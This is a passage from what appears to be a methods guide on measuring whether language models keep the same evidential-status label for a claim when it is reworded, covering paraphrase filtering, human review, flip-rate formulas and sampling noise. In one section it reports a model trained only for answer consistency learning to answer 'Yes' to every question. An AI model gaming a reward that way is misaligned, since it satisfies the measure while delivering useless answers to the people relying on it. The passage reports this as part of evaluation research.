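The last automatic step checks that the claim and its paraphrase entail each other. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Faghih and colleagues use BART-large-MNLI, a small model trained to make this judgement, and require a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. Both directions matter because "coffee lowers the risk" entails "coffee may lower the risk", but not the other way round.

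When no candidate paraphrase passes the filter, writing one by hand is better than dropping the claim. Delicately worded claims probably fail most often, so dropping them would leave an easier set. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), which describes a similar filter for rewriting informal claims before fact-checking, falls back on the original wording. A stability test can't do this, because comparing the original with itself wouldn't test the effect of rewording.

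### What the automatic checks may miss

There are several reasons to doubt that two-way entailment catches every added or missing hedge in practice. In theory it should, because the stronger claim does not follow from the weaker one.

One error comes from verbs such as "suspect", which do not imply that what follows is true. Putting a premise after such a verb cancels the entailment, but *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT then predicted entailment more often. GPT-4 predicted it less often but still made the mistake frequently. These models are old, but "has been reported to reduce" has the same structure and could cause the same error.

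Entailment scores also correlate only weakly with human judgement on longer texts. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of machine-written summaries of clinical trials, their correlation with people's faithfulness ratings was 0.30 across 51 pairs. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports that work from 2023 found ChatGPT had particular difficulty classifying hedged causal claims.

A similarity score would be a worse check than entailment. Such scores usually come from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) compares a confident statement about a user's access rights with several other versions of it. A true paraphrase had a similarity of 0.90, and a version that attributed the statement to someone had 0.95, so any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the attributed version. *MindCopilot* (2026), on writing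 with AI assistance, also notes that removing "some studies suggest" barely affects a similarity score.

None of this tests BART-large-MNLI on short claims with and without hedges. An evaluator can run this test by adding deliberately bad paraphrases, like those in the table above, to the candidates and counting how many pass the check.

A word list provides an easy extra check. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists hedges such as "might", "perhaps" and "appear", and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely". If the original and the paraphrase contain different numbers of either, a human reviewer checks the pair. The list lacks "suggest" and "reported", so it needs additions for this purpose. A difference in counts shouldn't be enough to reject a pair, because a listed word can have another meaning. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) describes a keyword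 method that classified a sentence containing "a certain body" as emphatic, although "certain" there has nothing to do with confidence.

### Human review

Faghih and colleagues had five annotators judge whether the questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". The annotators agreed with the automatic filter on 92% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, which suggests that 2% to 8% of the paraphrases that pass such a filter are faulty. The pairs were trivia and maths questions, and the share of faulty paraphrases could well be higher for claims whose label depends on a single word such as "may".

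Reviewers of claims need more detailed instructions. Karne's ask whether the two sentences make the same factual claim and, separately, whether the paraphrase sounds natural. Differences in style or word order don't matter, but the reviewer must mark the meaning as changed if the paraphrase does any of the following:

- flips a negation
- changes the tense in a way that affects the meaning
- changes a number
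- changes or omits a named person, place, organisation or date
- changes the modality
- reverses a comparison, or swaps subject and object
- omits, weakens or adds anything else that alters the claim

For evidential claims, it makes sense to name two more changes in meaning: turning a causal claim into a claim of association, and turning a claim into a report of that claim. Karne's reviewers also wrote a corrected version of each faulty paraphrase, so no sentence dropped out of the data.

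Karne's reviewers found fault with 12 of 300 English paraphrases, 11 of them because of the meaning. All 300 had already passed a similarity filter. This 4% failure rate is far below the 37.5% to 64% that Belem and colleagues found, possibly for several reasons. Karne used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a more detailed prompt. The sentences came from news, children's and travel texts, which probably contain fewer subtle hedges than scientific findings. Reviewers answering yes or no are also likely to overlook differences that would show up on a five-point scale. Assuming a rate as low as 4% for scientific claims would be risky.

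The two English reviewers agreed on all 100 pairs that both of them saw, but they accepted 99 and rejected only one, so their perfect agreement is weak evidence that they spot errors well. Including some pairs in which the paraphrase is known to change the claim's meaning gives a better test. Reviewers should also finish before anyone looks at the model's labels, because otherwise it is tempting to blame every label change on the paraphrase.

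### Paraphrases written by people

Machine-written paraphrases may make a model look more stable than it is. For *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) collected 7,782 human-written and 7,295 machine-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems and checked them all by hand. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was more consistent on the machine-written paraphrases in three of the four datasets. The human-written paraphrases changed the words and sentence structure more.

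People also strayed further from the original meaning, which the study allowed as long as the answer to the problem stayed the same. For example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" counted as a valid paraphrase of "The man got a discount." A test of evidential status needs a stricter standard, which this paraphrase would fail because it adds a quantity. Part of the difference may therefore come from looser paraphrasing, and current models may also behave differently from RoBERTa. Still, including some human-written paraphrases that meet the stricter standard would show whether the machine-written ones are too easy.

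### Correcting for the bad paraphrases that remain

Some bad paraphrases will get through any filter, and how much they matter depends on how the model reacts to them. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, measured this in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For 114 of 861 questions, at least one rewrite changed the model's answer. Some rewrites changed the question itself, for example from "Is X present?" to "Can you rule out X?" When those rewrites and the ones that reversed the question with a negation were excluded, the answer still changed for 104 questions, so the bad rewrites accounted for only ten of the 114.

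In other cases the effect can be much larger. Let *f* be the observed share of pairs whose labels differ, *q* the share of pairs that are invalid, and *u* the share of invalid pairs whose labels differ. The share among valid pairs, *v*, follows from

*f* = (1 − *q*)*v* + *qu*, so *v* = (*f* − *qu*) / (1 − *q*).

Suppose labels differ in 12% of pairs, 5% of pairs are invalid, and labels differ in 80% of the invalid ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, 120 have different labels. Fifty pairs are invalid, and they account for 40 of the 120. That leaves 80 changes among 950 valid pairs, or about 8.4%. Nearly a third of the apparent instability came from bad paraphrases. (Some of the remaining 8.4% will be due to chance.)

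The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *q* and *u*. If reviewers check a random sample of 200 pairs and find ten invalid, the true share of invalid pairs could plausibly be between 3% and 9%. With *u* still at 80%, the corrected rate would fall from 9.9% to 5.3% across that range. Ten invalid pairs are also far too few to estimate *u*.

Reviewers can work more efficiently by checking every pair whose labels differ, mixed with a sample of the others so that they can't tell which is which. In the example, they would find that 40 of the 120 changes came from invalid pairs, leaving 80 in the numerator. Missing all ten invalid pairs whose labels match would change the result only from 8.4% to 8.3%.

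Without a correction, paraphrases that change the claim's meaning also penalize the model that is better at detecting those changes. Suppose two models both change their labels on 8.4% of valid pairs, but the first changes its label on 80% of invalid pairs, because it detects most changes of meaning, and the second on only 10%. If 5% of pairs are invalid, the observed rate of label changes is 12% for the first model and 8.5% for the second.

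### Rewrites that should change the label

The X-ray results also suggest that the model may ignore changes of meaning. The researchers counted 750 of the 4,251 rewrites as changing what the question asked, which should have changed the answer. At about five rewrites per question, those 750 must cover roughly 150 questions or more. But the model's answer changed on only 114 questions in total, and on nearly all of those it also changed under a valid rewrite. The developers had trained the model to answer rewrites consistently, and it may have learned to do so even when the answer should differ. Alternatively, the rules used to classify the rewrites may have been too crude, since people had individually reviewed rewrites for only 28 of the 861 questions.

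An evaluator can test for this with control rewrites, small edits that change the claim enough to give it a different reference label. For example, "Drinking coffee every day lowers men's risk of Parkinson's disease" is contested, but "Men who drink coffee every day have a lower risk of Parkinson's disease" is established. Each control rewrite needs its own reference label, from the same kind of source as the original's, because many changes of meaning don't change the label. Replacing "some" with "a few" in an established claim, for example, will usually produce another established claim.

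The controls should include changes to scope and causal wording as well as hedges, because a model that labels a claim "speculative" whenever it contains "may" would respond to added hedges regardless of the evidence. Some edits should strengthen claims and others weaken them, so that a general drift toward one label isn't mistaken for understanding.

Reports should include both how often the label changes on control pairs and how often it changes to the correct one. Suppose a model changes its label on 26 of 40 control pairs (65%) and gives the new reference label on 22 of them (55% of all pairs). If the same model changes its label on 8.4% of valid paraphrases, it is clearly responding to meaning, although its label stays the same on 35% of the control pairs. The constant model from the ten-claim example never changes its label on a valid paraphrase, but it never changes it on a control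 pair either.

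## Computing flip rates across wordings

Once the model has labelled every checked wording, the evaluator can count how often the labels for a claim differ. Depending on the counting method, the same labels can give figures as far apart as 20% and 100%.

### Four ways to count

If we take one draw per wording and use only the first turn, we can write the label *L*(*i*, *w*, *r*, *t*) as *L*(*i*, *w*). Suppose there are *n* claims, each with an original wording (*w* = 0) and *m* paraphrases. Let *d*(*a*, *b*) be 1 if labels *a* and *b* differ and 0 if they match.

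- The *pair-level flip rate against the original* compares each paraphrase with the original wording: *P*₀ = Σ *d*(*L*(*i*, *w*), *L*(*i*, 0)) / *nm*, summed over all claims and paraphrases.
- The *pair-level flip rate over all pairs* also compares the paraphrases with each other. Each claim has *m*(*m* + 1)/2 pairs of wordings, so *P* = Σ *d*(*L*(*i*, *v*), *L*(*i*, *w*)) / (*nm*(*m* + 1)/2), summed over all claims and all pairs *v* < *w*.
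- The *claim-level flip rate* is the share of claims on which at least one wording gets a different label: *C* = Σ max *d*(*L*(*i*, *w*), *L*(*i*, 0)) / *n*, where the maximum is over the paraphrases of claim *i*.
- The *mismatch rate* is the share of claims on which the original wording gets a different label from the majority: *M* = Σ *d*(*L*(*i*, 0), Maj(*i*)) / *n*, where Maj(*i*) is the most common label across the wordings of claim *i*.

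In the ten-claim example, the varying model labels one of each claim's four wordings differently from the other three. On eight claims that wording is a paraphrase, so one of the three comparisons with the original differs. On claims 5 and 8 it is the original, so all three differ. That makes 8 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 14 differing pairs out of 30. If all six pairs of wordings are compared, three differ on every claim, because the odd wording is in three of the pairs.

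| Rate | Count for the varying model | Varying | Constant | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair-level, against the original | 14 of 30 pairs | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Pair-level, all pairs | 30 of 60 pairs | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claim-level | 10 of 10 claims | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mismatch with the majority | 2 of 10 claims | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The constant and fixed models score 0% on all four because neither ever changes its label for a claim. Training can turn a real model into a constant one. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about chest X-rays, to give the same answer to paraphrases of a question. When they rewarded only consistency, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

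Two labels can tie for the majority, for example when two of four wordings get "established" and two get "contested". The evaluator needs to choose a rule for ties before seeing the results. Reporting the number of tied claims separately is safer than letting a program pick whichever label comes first in the alphabet.

### How much depends on the original wording

The original wording is often just the sentence the evaluator wrote first or copied from a guideline. If paraphrase 1 had been the original in the ten-claim example, the original would have had the odd label on three claims instead of two. The pair-level rate against the original would be 16 of 30, or 53.3%, and the mismatch rate would be 30%. These rates would be 33.3% and 0% if the original never had the odd label, and both would be 100% if it always did.

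The other two rates don't depend on which wording is treated as the original. The rate over all pairs is the average of the rates against the original when each wording serves as the original in turn, which in the four-wording example are 46.7%, 53.3%, 53.3% and 46.7%. The claim-level rate stays the same because a claim has a paraphrase whose label differs from the original's exactly when its labels are not all identical.

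Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested how much this choice matters using *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 paraphrases. On a subset of 500 questions, rates based on the original correlated at 0.94 with rates over all pairs, and both ranked the models in the same order. They prefer to compare with the original because hospitals may have a standard way to phrase a question. Claims about evidence rarely have a standard wording, so the rate over all pairs is the better default for evidential-status labels. The mismatch rate is still useful to someone who asks only once and wants to know how often a typical rewording would have changed the label.

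Faghih and colleagues use a common variant of the all-pairs rate that gives lower figures. They compute 1 − Σ*p*², where *p* is the share of wordings that receive each label. For the varying model, this is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 37.5% instead of 50%, because the formula also pairs each wording with itself. With *m* + 1 wordings, multiplying by (*m* + 1)/*m* gives the all-pairs rate.

### Why more paraphrases raise the claim-level rate

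Each additional paraphrase gives the model another chance to change its label. If every paraphrase gets a different label from the original with probability *f*, independently of the others, then all *m* match the original with probability (1 − *f*)^*m*. The expected claim-level rate is therefore

*C* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

When *f* is 5%, the claim-level rate is 14.3% for three paraphrases, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty, though the model is equally stable in all three cases.

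PSF-Med has data on this for MedGemma-4B. Its pair-level rate on X-rays from a Boston hospital was 4.8%, and it stayed about the same however many paraphrases a question had. The claim-level rate (here, the share of questions with at least one changed answer) did not:

| Paraphrases per question | Questions | Observed claim-level rate | Predicted from 4.8% if flips were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
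| 3 | 1,247 | 12.4% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 2,018 | 15.1% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 1,733 | 18.2% | 21.8% |

Each row covers different questions, so the increase may not be due only to the number of paraphrases, but the steady pair-level rate suggests that this is the main reason. The observed rates are below the predictions because flips cluster. Some questions are borderline and flip under several paraphrases, and when the original wording gets an unusual answer, most of its paraphrases disagree with it.

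Flips can also be more spread out than they would be by chance. In the ten-claim example, an evaluator who used one randomly chosen paraphrase per claim would find an average claim-level rate of 46.7%. The average would be 73.3% with two paraphrases and 100% with all three. The formula underestimates these last two rates, predicting 71.6% and 84.8%, because the varying model has exactly one odd label on each claim.

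A claim-level rate cannot be interpreted without knowing the number of paraphrases per claim. When some claims have more paraphrases than others, the evaluator can draw the same number at random from each claim, compute the rate, and average over many draws. Pair-level rates only need to be averaged within each claim first, so that claims with many paraphrases do not dominate the total.

Flip rates also depend on the kind of paraphrase. In PSF-Med, replacing words with synonyms changed 6–8% of answers, and restructuring the sentence changed 10–15%. Reframing the question about a finding's presence, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", changed 25–35%. Two evaluators testing the same model with the same number of paraphrases could get very different rates if only one used mostly synonyms.

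Published flip rates are easy to misread for all these reasons. Sadanandan and Behzadan define the flip rate per question, but their main results are per paraphrase, ranging from 3.3% to 36.8% across models on the Boston X-rays. For MedGemma-4B on those X-rays, the paper gives a pair-level rate of 4.8% in one place and 6.7% in another, where a language model had filtered the paraphrases. The follow-up on consistency training mentions a pair-level rate of 0.16% for the benchmark and measures 14.6% on a subset of 158 questions. Different subsets and versions of the data probably explain much of the spread, but readers can't tell that from the term "flip rate" alone.

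### Direction and distance

None of the four rates shows how far a label moved or in which direction. The evaluator can measure both by scoring speculative as 0, contested as 1 and established as 2, then subtracting the original's score from the paraphrase's. The difference is positive if the paraphrase received the more certain label and negative if the original did. A difference of 2 or −2 means the label skipped the middle category.

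This order is a convention, because a contested claim has been studied more than a speculative one but doesn't necessarily have more evidence in its favour. Moves between those two labels are best reported separately, and described as gains or losses of confidence only after checking the claims.

A table of label changes contains all of this information. Here it is for the varying model's 30 comparisons with the original:

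| Label for the original wording | Paraphrase: established | Paraphrase: contested | Paraphrase: speculative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established | 8 | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| Contested | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Speculative | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The 16 pairs on the diagonal match, and the 14 off it are flips. Seven flips are towards less certainty (from established to contested) and seven towards more (five from contested to established, two from speculative to contested). All 14 flips are between neighbouring labels, and the varying model's labels show no overall drift.

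Another model could have the same 46.7% rate with all 14 flips going from established to contested. It would understate the evidence when someone reworded a well-supported claim, a more predictable fault that is perhaps easier to fix. A third model could have 14 flips between established and speculative, and its users would read either that a question is settled or that hardly anyone has studied it. Any flip rate should come with this table, plus a row and column for refusals and another row and column for unreadable answers.

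Consistent drift also occurs in real data. When Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase the short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, GPT-4o declined to answer 63.6% of the paraphrases, compared with 55.8% of the originals. The share rose from 54.4% to 65.1% for GPT-3.5 but fell slightly for Llama 3 8B. A difference in style between GPT-4.1-mini's paraphrases and the original questions may explain these shifts.

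The same could happen with evidential claims. Models often make a finding sound more certain when they paraphrase it, so a net drift towards "established" is a reason to recheck the paraphrases before attributing the drift to the model under test.

### Stable accuracy, changing answers

Faghih and colleagues also compared average accuracy with changes on individual questions. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of math problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, Qwen 2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen 3. They used deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, so that chance wouldn't affect the comparison.

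Average accuracy usually differed by no more than 5 percentage points between the original questions and the paraphrases, and never by more than 7.3. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting grades.

GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA show that accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. The model answered 38.3% of the 1,040 questions correctly in their original wording, and its majority answer across paraphrases was correct on 38.4%. The paper's percentages imply that about 45 correct answers became wrong or missing, about 46 wrong or missing answers became correct, and about 54 switched between a wrong answer and no answer. The mismatch rate was therefore 13.9%, with a net gain of one correct answer. On TruthfulQA, Qwen 3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% both before and after paraphrasing, with a mismatch rate of 23.1%.

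The study graded answers to the factual questions as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so two different wrong answers counted as a match. In this respect it probably understates how often the answers changed. An evidential-status test compares the labels themselves, so it would count a switch from "contested" to "speculative" on an established claim as a flip, even though both labels are wrong.

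The 47% figure also seems to exclude the original wordings. On SimpleQA, Qwen 3 0.6B has a mismatch rate of 9.1% but conflicting grades in only 8.2% of sets, which would be impossible if the sets included the original. The paper's appendix gives separate conflict rates for questions that a model first answered correctly and questions that it didn't. For Qwen 3 1.7B on SimpleQA, the combined rate is about 61%, compared with 47% in the main results, most likely because the appendix includes the original wording.

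Some of the lowest mismatch rates in the study came from models that rarely answered. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B declined about 96% and 97% of the SimpleQA questions and had mismatch rates of 2.6% and 1.8%. They were stable for much the same reason as the constant model. The comparison is fairer within the Qwen 3 family, where larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent, though some inconsistency remained.

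### The nearest labelling tasks

Answering a factual question is different from choosing one of three labels for a claim. Several studies come closer to the labeling task, but none uses evidential-status labels.

In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded only the instruction, so their results don't directly measure the effect of rewording a claim. The 25 models they tested include Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and several from the DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but none from OpenAI.

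Asked whether a statement is factually correct, yes or no, Claude Opus 4.7 changed its answer on 4.0% of items when the question was reworded, and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 2.4%. When they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, the figures were 26.4% and 16.0%, and the median across all 25 models was 24%. Part of this is the noise floor, the rate at which labels differ when the identical prompt is repeated. With the noise floor subtracted and models that were too inconsistent with themselves excluded, the average flip rate due to rewording was 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for factual correctness, 4.5 for choosing the response that people preferred, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages.

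Much of the gap comes from the number of labels. Most changes on the coherence scale seem to have been by a single point, and when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the average penalty fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A three-label evidential scale might fall somewhere in between, but that's a guess. Using fewer labels also hides more changes, since a model can go from near-certainty to barely favoring "yes" without changing its label.

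In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". They measured consistency as the share of a question's paraphrases that got the most common answer. This share was about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, 90% to 91% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and somewhat lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The difference was clearer on a coefficient that discounts agreement expected by chance, which was about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B and 0.64 to 0.67 for the other three models.

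A consistency of 90% can mean a flip rate considerably higher than 10%. With five paraphrases per question, it means an average of one minority answer for every two questions. If each minority answer falls on a different question, half of all questions have conflicting answers, and the flip rate over all pairs of paraphrases is 20%. If the minority answers fall two to a question and match each other, a quarter of the questions have conflicting answers, and the flip rate is 15%.

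Some of those changes may also have been reasonable. One of the two researchers checked all the paraphrases alone, and the example they print doesn't closely match the original question. The original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and one paraphrase is whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone could consistently say yes to the paraphrase and no to the original. The researchers also told the models to be strict yes-or-no answerers, which probably discouraged "Neither", the answer closest to "contested".

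*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) is closer in subject, since its models judge whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. But its guidelines for checking paraphrases allow "consistently outperforms" to be reworded as "arguably outperforms", which changes the claim for the purpose of measuring evidential status.

Models change their labels far more often on borderline items than on easy ones. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models labelled conditions that an automated checker might have to verify. Some conditions were borderline, and a panel of models had agreed unanimously on others. When a fixed template varied the phrasing around each condition, Claude Opus changed its label on 33% of the borderline cases and 5% of the unanimous ones, while GPT-4o did so on 44% and 7%. At Opus's rates, a test set of 10% borderline and 90% unanimous items would have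 an overall flip rate of 7.8%, and an even split would have a rate of 19%.

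## Separating the effect of wording from sampling noise

A flip rate reflects both the effect of rewording and sampling noise. Suppose a model labels a claim "established" in 80% of fresh conversations and "contested" in the other 20%, whatever the wording. If an evaluator samples one label for each of two wordings, the labels will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The evaluator would therefore report an average flip rate of 32%, even though the wording has no effect on the model's labels.

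The *noise floor* is the rate at which labels differ when the evaluator repeats the same wording. Here it is also 32%. The *excess flip rate* is the flip rate between wordings minus the noise floor, so here it is zero.

### What the excess measures

Let *q*ₖ be the probability that the model gives label *k* under the first wording, and *q*′ₖ the probability under the second.

- Two draws for different wordings differ with probability 1 − Σ *q*ₖ*q*′ₖ.
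- Two draws for the first wording differ with probability 1 − Σ *q*ₖ², and two draws for the second differ with probability 1 − Σ *q*′ₖ². The noise floor for the pair of wordings is the average of these two.

Subtracting the noise floor from the disagreement between wordings gives

½Σ *q*ₖ² + ½Σ *q*′ₖ² − Σ *q*ₖ*q*′ₖ = ½Σ (*q*ₖ − *q*′ₖ)² = ½‖*q* − *q*′‖².

So the excess is half the squared distance between the two label distributions. It is zero only if the distributions are identical.

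Now suppose the rewording reverses the split, from 80/20 to 20/80. The labels differ with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 68%. The noise floor is still 32%, because each wording is as noisy as before. The excess is therefore 36 percentage points. The table shows three more cases.

| First wording (established/contested) | Second wording | Flip rate between wordings | Noise floor | Excess |
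| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| 80/20 | 70/30 | 38% | 37% | 1 point |
| 95/5 | 55/45 | 45.5% | 29.5% | 16 points |
| 80/20 | 20/80 | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The squaring shrinks modest shifts to almost nothing. Moving ten points of probability from one label to the other produces an excess of only one point. An average excess of one point could therefore mean that rewording shifts every claim by ten points, or that it completely reverses the label on 1% of claims and leaves the rest unchanged. The evaluator has to look at individual claims to distinguish these faults.

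### Estimating the rates from draws

The evaluator doesn't know *q* and *q*′, and needs at least two draws per wording to estimate the noise floor. The estimate is the share of pairs of draws from the same wording whose labels differ. Five draws make ten pairs, so if four draws are "established" and one is "contested", four of the ten pairs differ and the estimate is 40%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) uses this definition to study models that judge other models' answers, and excludes any item with fewer than two readable runs. To estimate the rate between wordings, the evaluator compares every draw of one wording with every draw of the other.

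Putting the observed shares straight into 1 − Σ *q*ₖ² makes the noise floor too low because, as with flip rates over wordings, the formula pairs each draw with itself. With two draws per wording from an 80/20 model, the estimated floor averages 16% instead of 32%, and the evaluator would report a 16-point wording effect that doesn't exist. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes the same bias in estimates of how much models differ in ability. Errors in those estimates look like real differences until the analyst subtracts them.

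The correct estimate can be negative for a single claim. If two wordings are sampled twice each and both get one "established" and one "contested", two of the four pairs between wordings differ (50%) but both pairs within wordings do (100%), so the estimated excess is −50 points. The evaluator should keep negative values when averaging over claims, because setting them to zero would push the average up.

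Every wording, including each paraphrase, needs repeated draws. In the 95/5 against 55/45 case, the noise floor is 9.5% for the first wording and 49.5% for the second. An evaluator who repeated only the first would subtract 9.5% from the 45.5% disagreement between the two wordings and report an excess of 36 points, more than twice the true 16.

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, had eight open models sort 4,000 news articles into four categories, using a base prompt and three paraphrases. They ran all four prompts three times but used only the base prompt's runs as the control, which leaves out any extra noise under the paraphrases. Their control also measures how often all three runs give an article the same label, while they compare paraphrases with the base prompt one pair of answers at a time. If a model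 gives an article one label 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two answers match 68% of the time, but three all match only 52% of the time. The control therefore overstates how much chance contributes to the paraphrase results.

Published noise rates also use different definitions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini 50 times which of two responses was better, for each of 29 questions. Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of trials that differ from the most common answer. A model that splits 80/20 between two answers therefore has a flip rate of 20%, although two of its trials would disagree 32% of the time. The average flip rate was 13.6%, which corresponds to disagreement in between 13.6% and 23.5% of pairs of trials if no question had more than two different answers. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two responses in each trial,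 so some of the changes may be due to order rather than sampling.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely word. If that made the model deterministic, the noise floor would be zero and every label change would be an effect of wording.

But temperature 0 hides how close the choice was. If a model answers with a single word and its probabilities move from 51/49 under one wording to 49/51 under another, the label at temperature 0 flips every time, although the excess under normal sampling is 0.04 points. In the 95/5 against 55/45 case, the label at temperature 0 is "established" both times, so the flip rate is zero. Yet users who ask with the second wording would see "contested" in 45% of conversations instead of 5%. If the model reasons before it answers, temperature 0 also produces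 only one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the label the model gives most often under normal sampling.

Turning off sampling doesn't make the labels better either. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Without sampling, the models' accuracy (averaged over the two classes) was 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%, slightly below the average for a single sampled run. A majority vote of three sampled runs reached 61.4%, 72.3% and 80.6%.

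It is usually better to test at the temperature that the model's users get. Sometimes the provider allows only one temperature. OpenAI fixed the temperature of its o1 model at 1, and Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, found a provider that rejected 0 and accepted only 0.6.

Hosted models can also give different outputs for the same prompt at temperature 0. A provider's servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when the top two are nearly tied.

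Zhu and Zhang asked a hosted model to rank ten candidate solutions in each of 100 requests, then sent byte-identical requests at least 24 hours later. The ranking was the same in 78 of the 100 cases. Comparing full rankings overstates the instability, because swapping any two neighbours counts as a change. The top-ranked candidate, which is more like a single label, stayed the same in 95 cases.

The delay between runs did not cause the disagreement. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the test, median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across four providers. They also ran an open model on their own server, using software designed to make results independent of batch size. Rankings differed in 1.3% of pairs when the server was quiet and in 10.8% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Load can therefore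 cause this much variation, but the experiment can't show that it is the cause at commercial providers.

For single verdicts, the noise varies widely between models. Ayyagari had four models on Google's cloud platform compare pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%. On another benchmark, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 9.7%. These rates are lower bounds, because the platform may have answered some repeated requests from a cache. In Yagubyan's study, temperature 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) describes a similar test with 20 identical calls for each of 500 legal questions. Leading models sometimes named different winners for the same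 case from one call to the next.

Sampling noise tends to affect a minority of items. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.5% of the comparisons on the first benchmark got the same verdict in all ten runs. On the remaining comparisons, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. Ayyagari takes these comparisons to be mostly close calls. A noise floor measured on easy claims therefore shouldn't be used for borderline ones.

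The evaluator needs to measure each model's noise floor on the same claims and in the same period as the paraphrases, with all the requests in random order. In a second round of tests by Zhu and Zhang, the median agreement within a day ranged from 78% to 82.5% over five days. Someone who ran the paraphrases on the worst day and the repeats on the best would have mistaken this 4.5-point difference for an effect of wording. The information providers return with each answer doesn't help much. OpenAI includes a "fingerprint" of the server configuration, but answers with the same fingerprint agreed less often (85.4%) than answers with different ones (88.4%).

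### Splitting the variance

Some researchers measure the same two effects as parts of a variance. Let *Y* be 1 if a draw gets a particular label and 0 otherwise. By the law of total variance,

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | wording]) + E[Var(*Y* | wording)].

The first term is the variance between wordings, and the second is the average variance within a wording. Summed over the labels, the second term is the noise floor. The first term, summed the same way and multiplied by *W*/(*W* − 1) for *W* wordings, is the excess flip rate averaged over all pairs of wordings. In the 80/20 against 20/80 case, the total variance is 0.50, with 0.32 within wordings and 0.18 between them. There are two wordings, so the multiplier is 2 and the excess flip rate is 0.36.

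Three studies split variance along these lines, but they make different assumptions about run-to-run variation.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes that keep the meaning, and recorded whether each model's answer was correct. They split the variance in correctness into a part due to differences in question difficulty and a part due to the alterations. The alterations accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

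With only one answer per version of a question, however, the second part includes all the run-to-run noise, so Romanou and colleagues call it an upper bound. The bound can be very loose. If a model answered every version of every question correctly 80% of the time, wording would have no effect, but nearly all of the model's variance would count as sensitivity to the alterations. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, which probably makes the bound for that model tighter.

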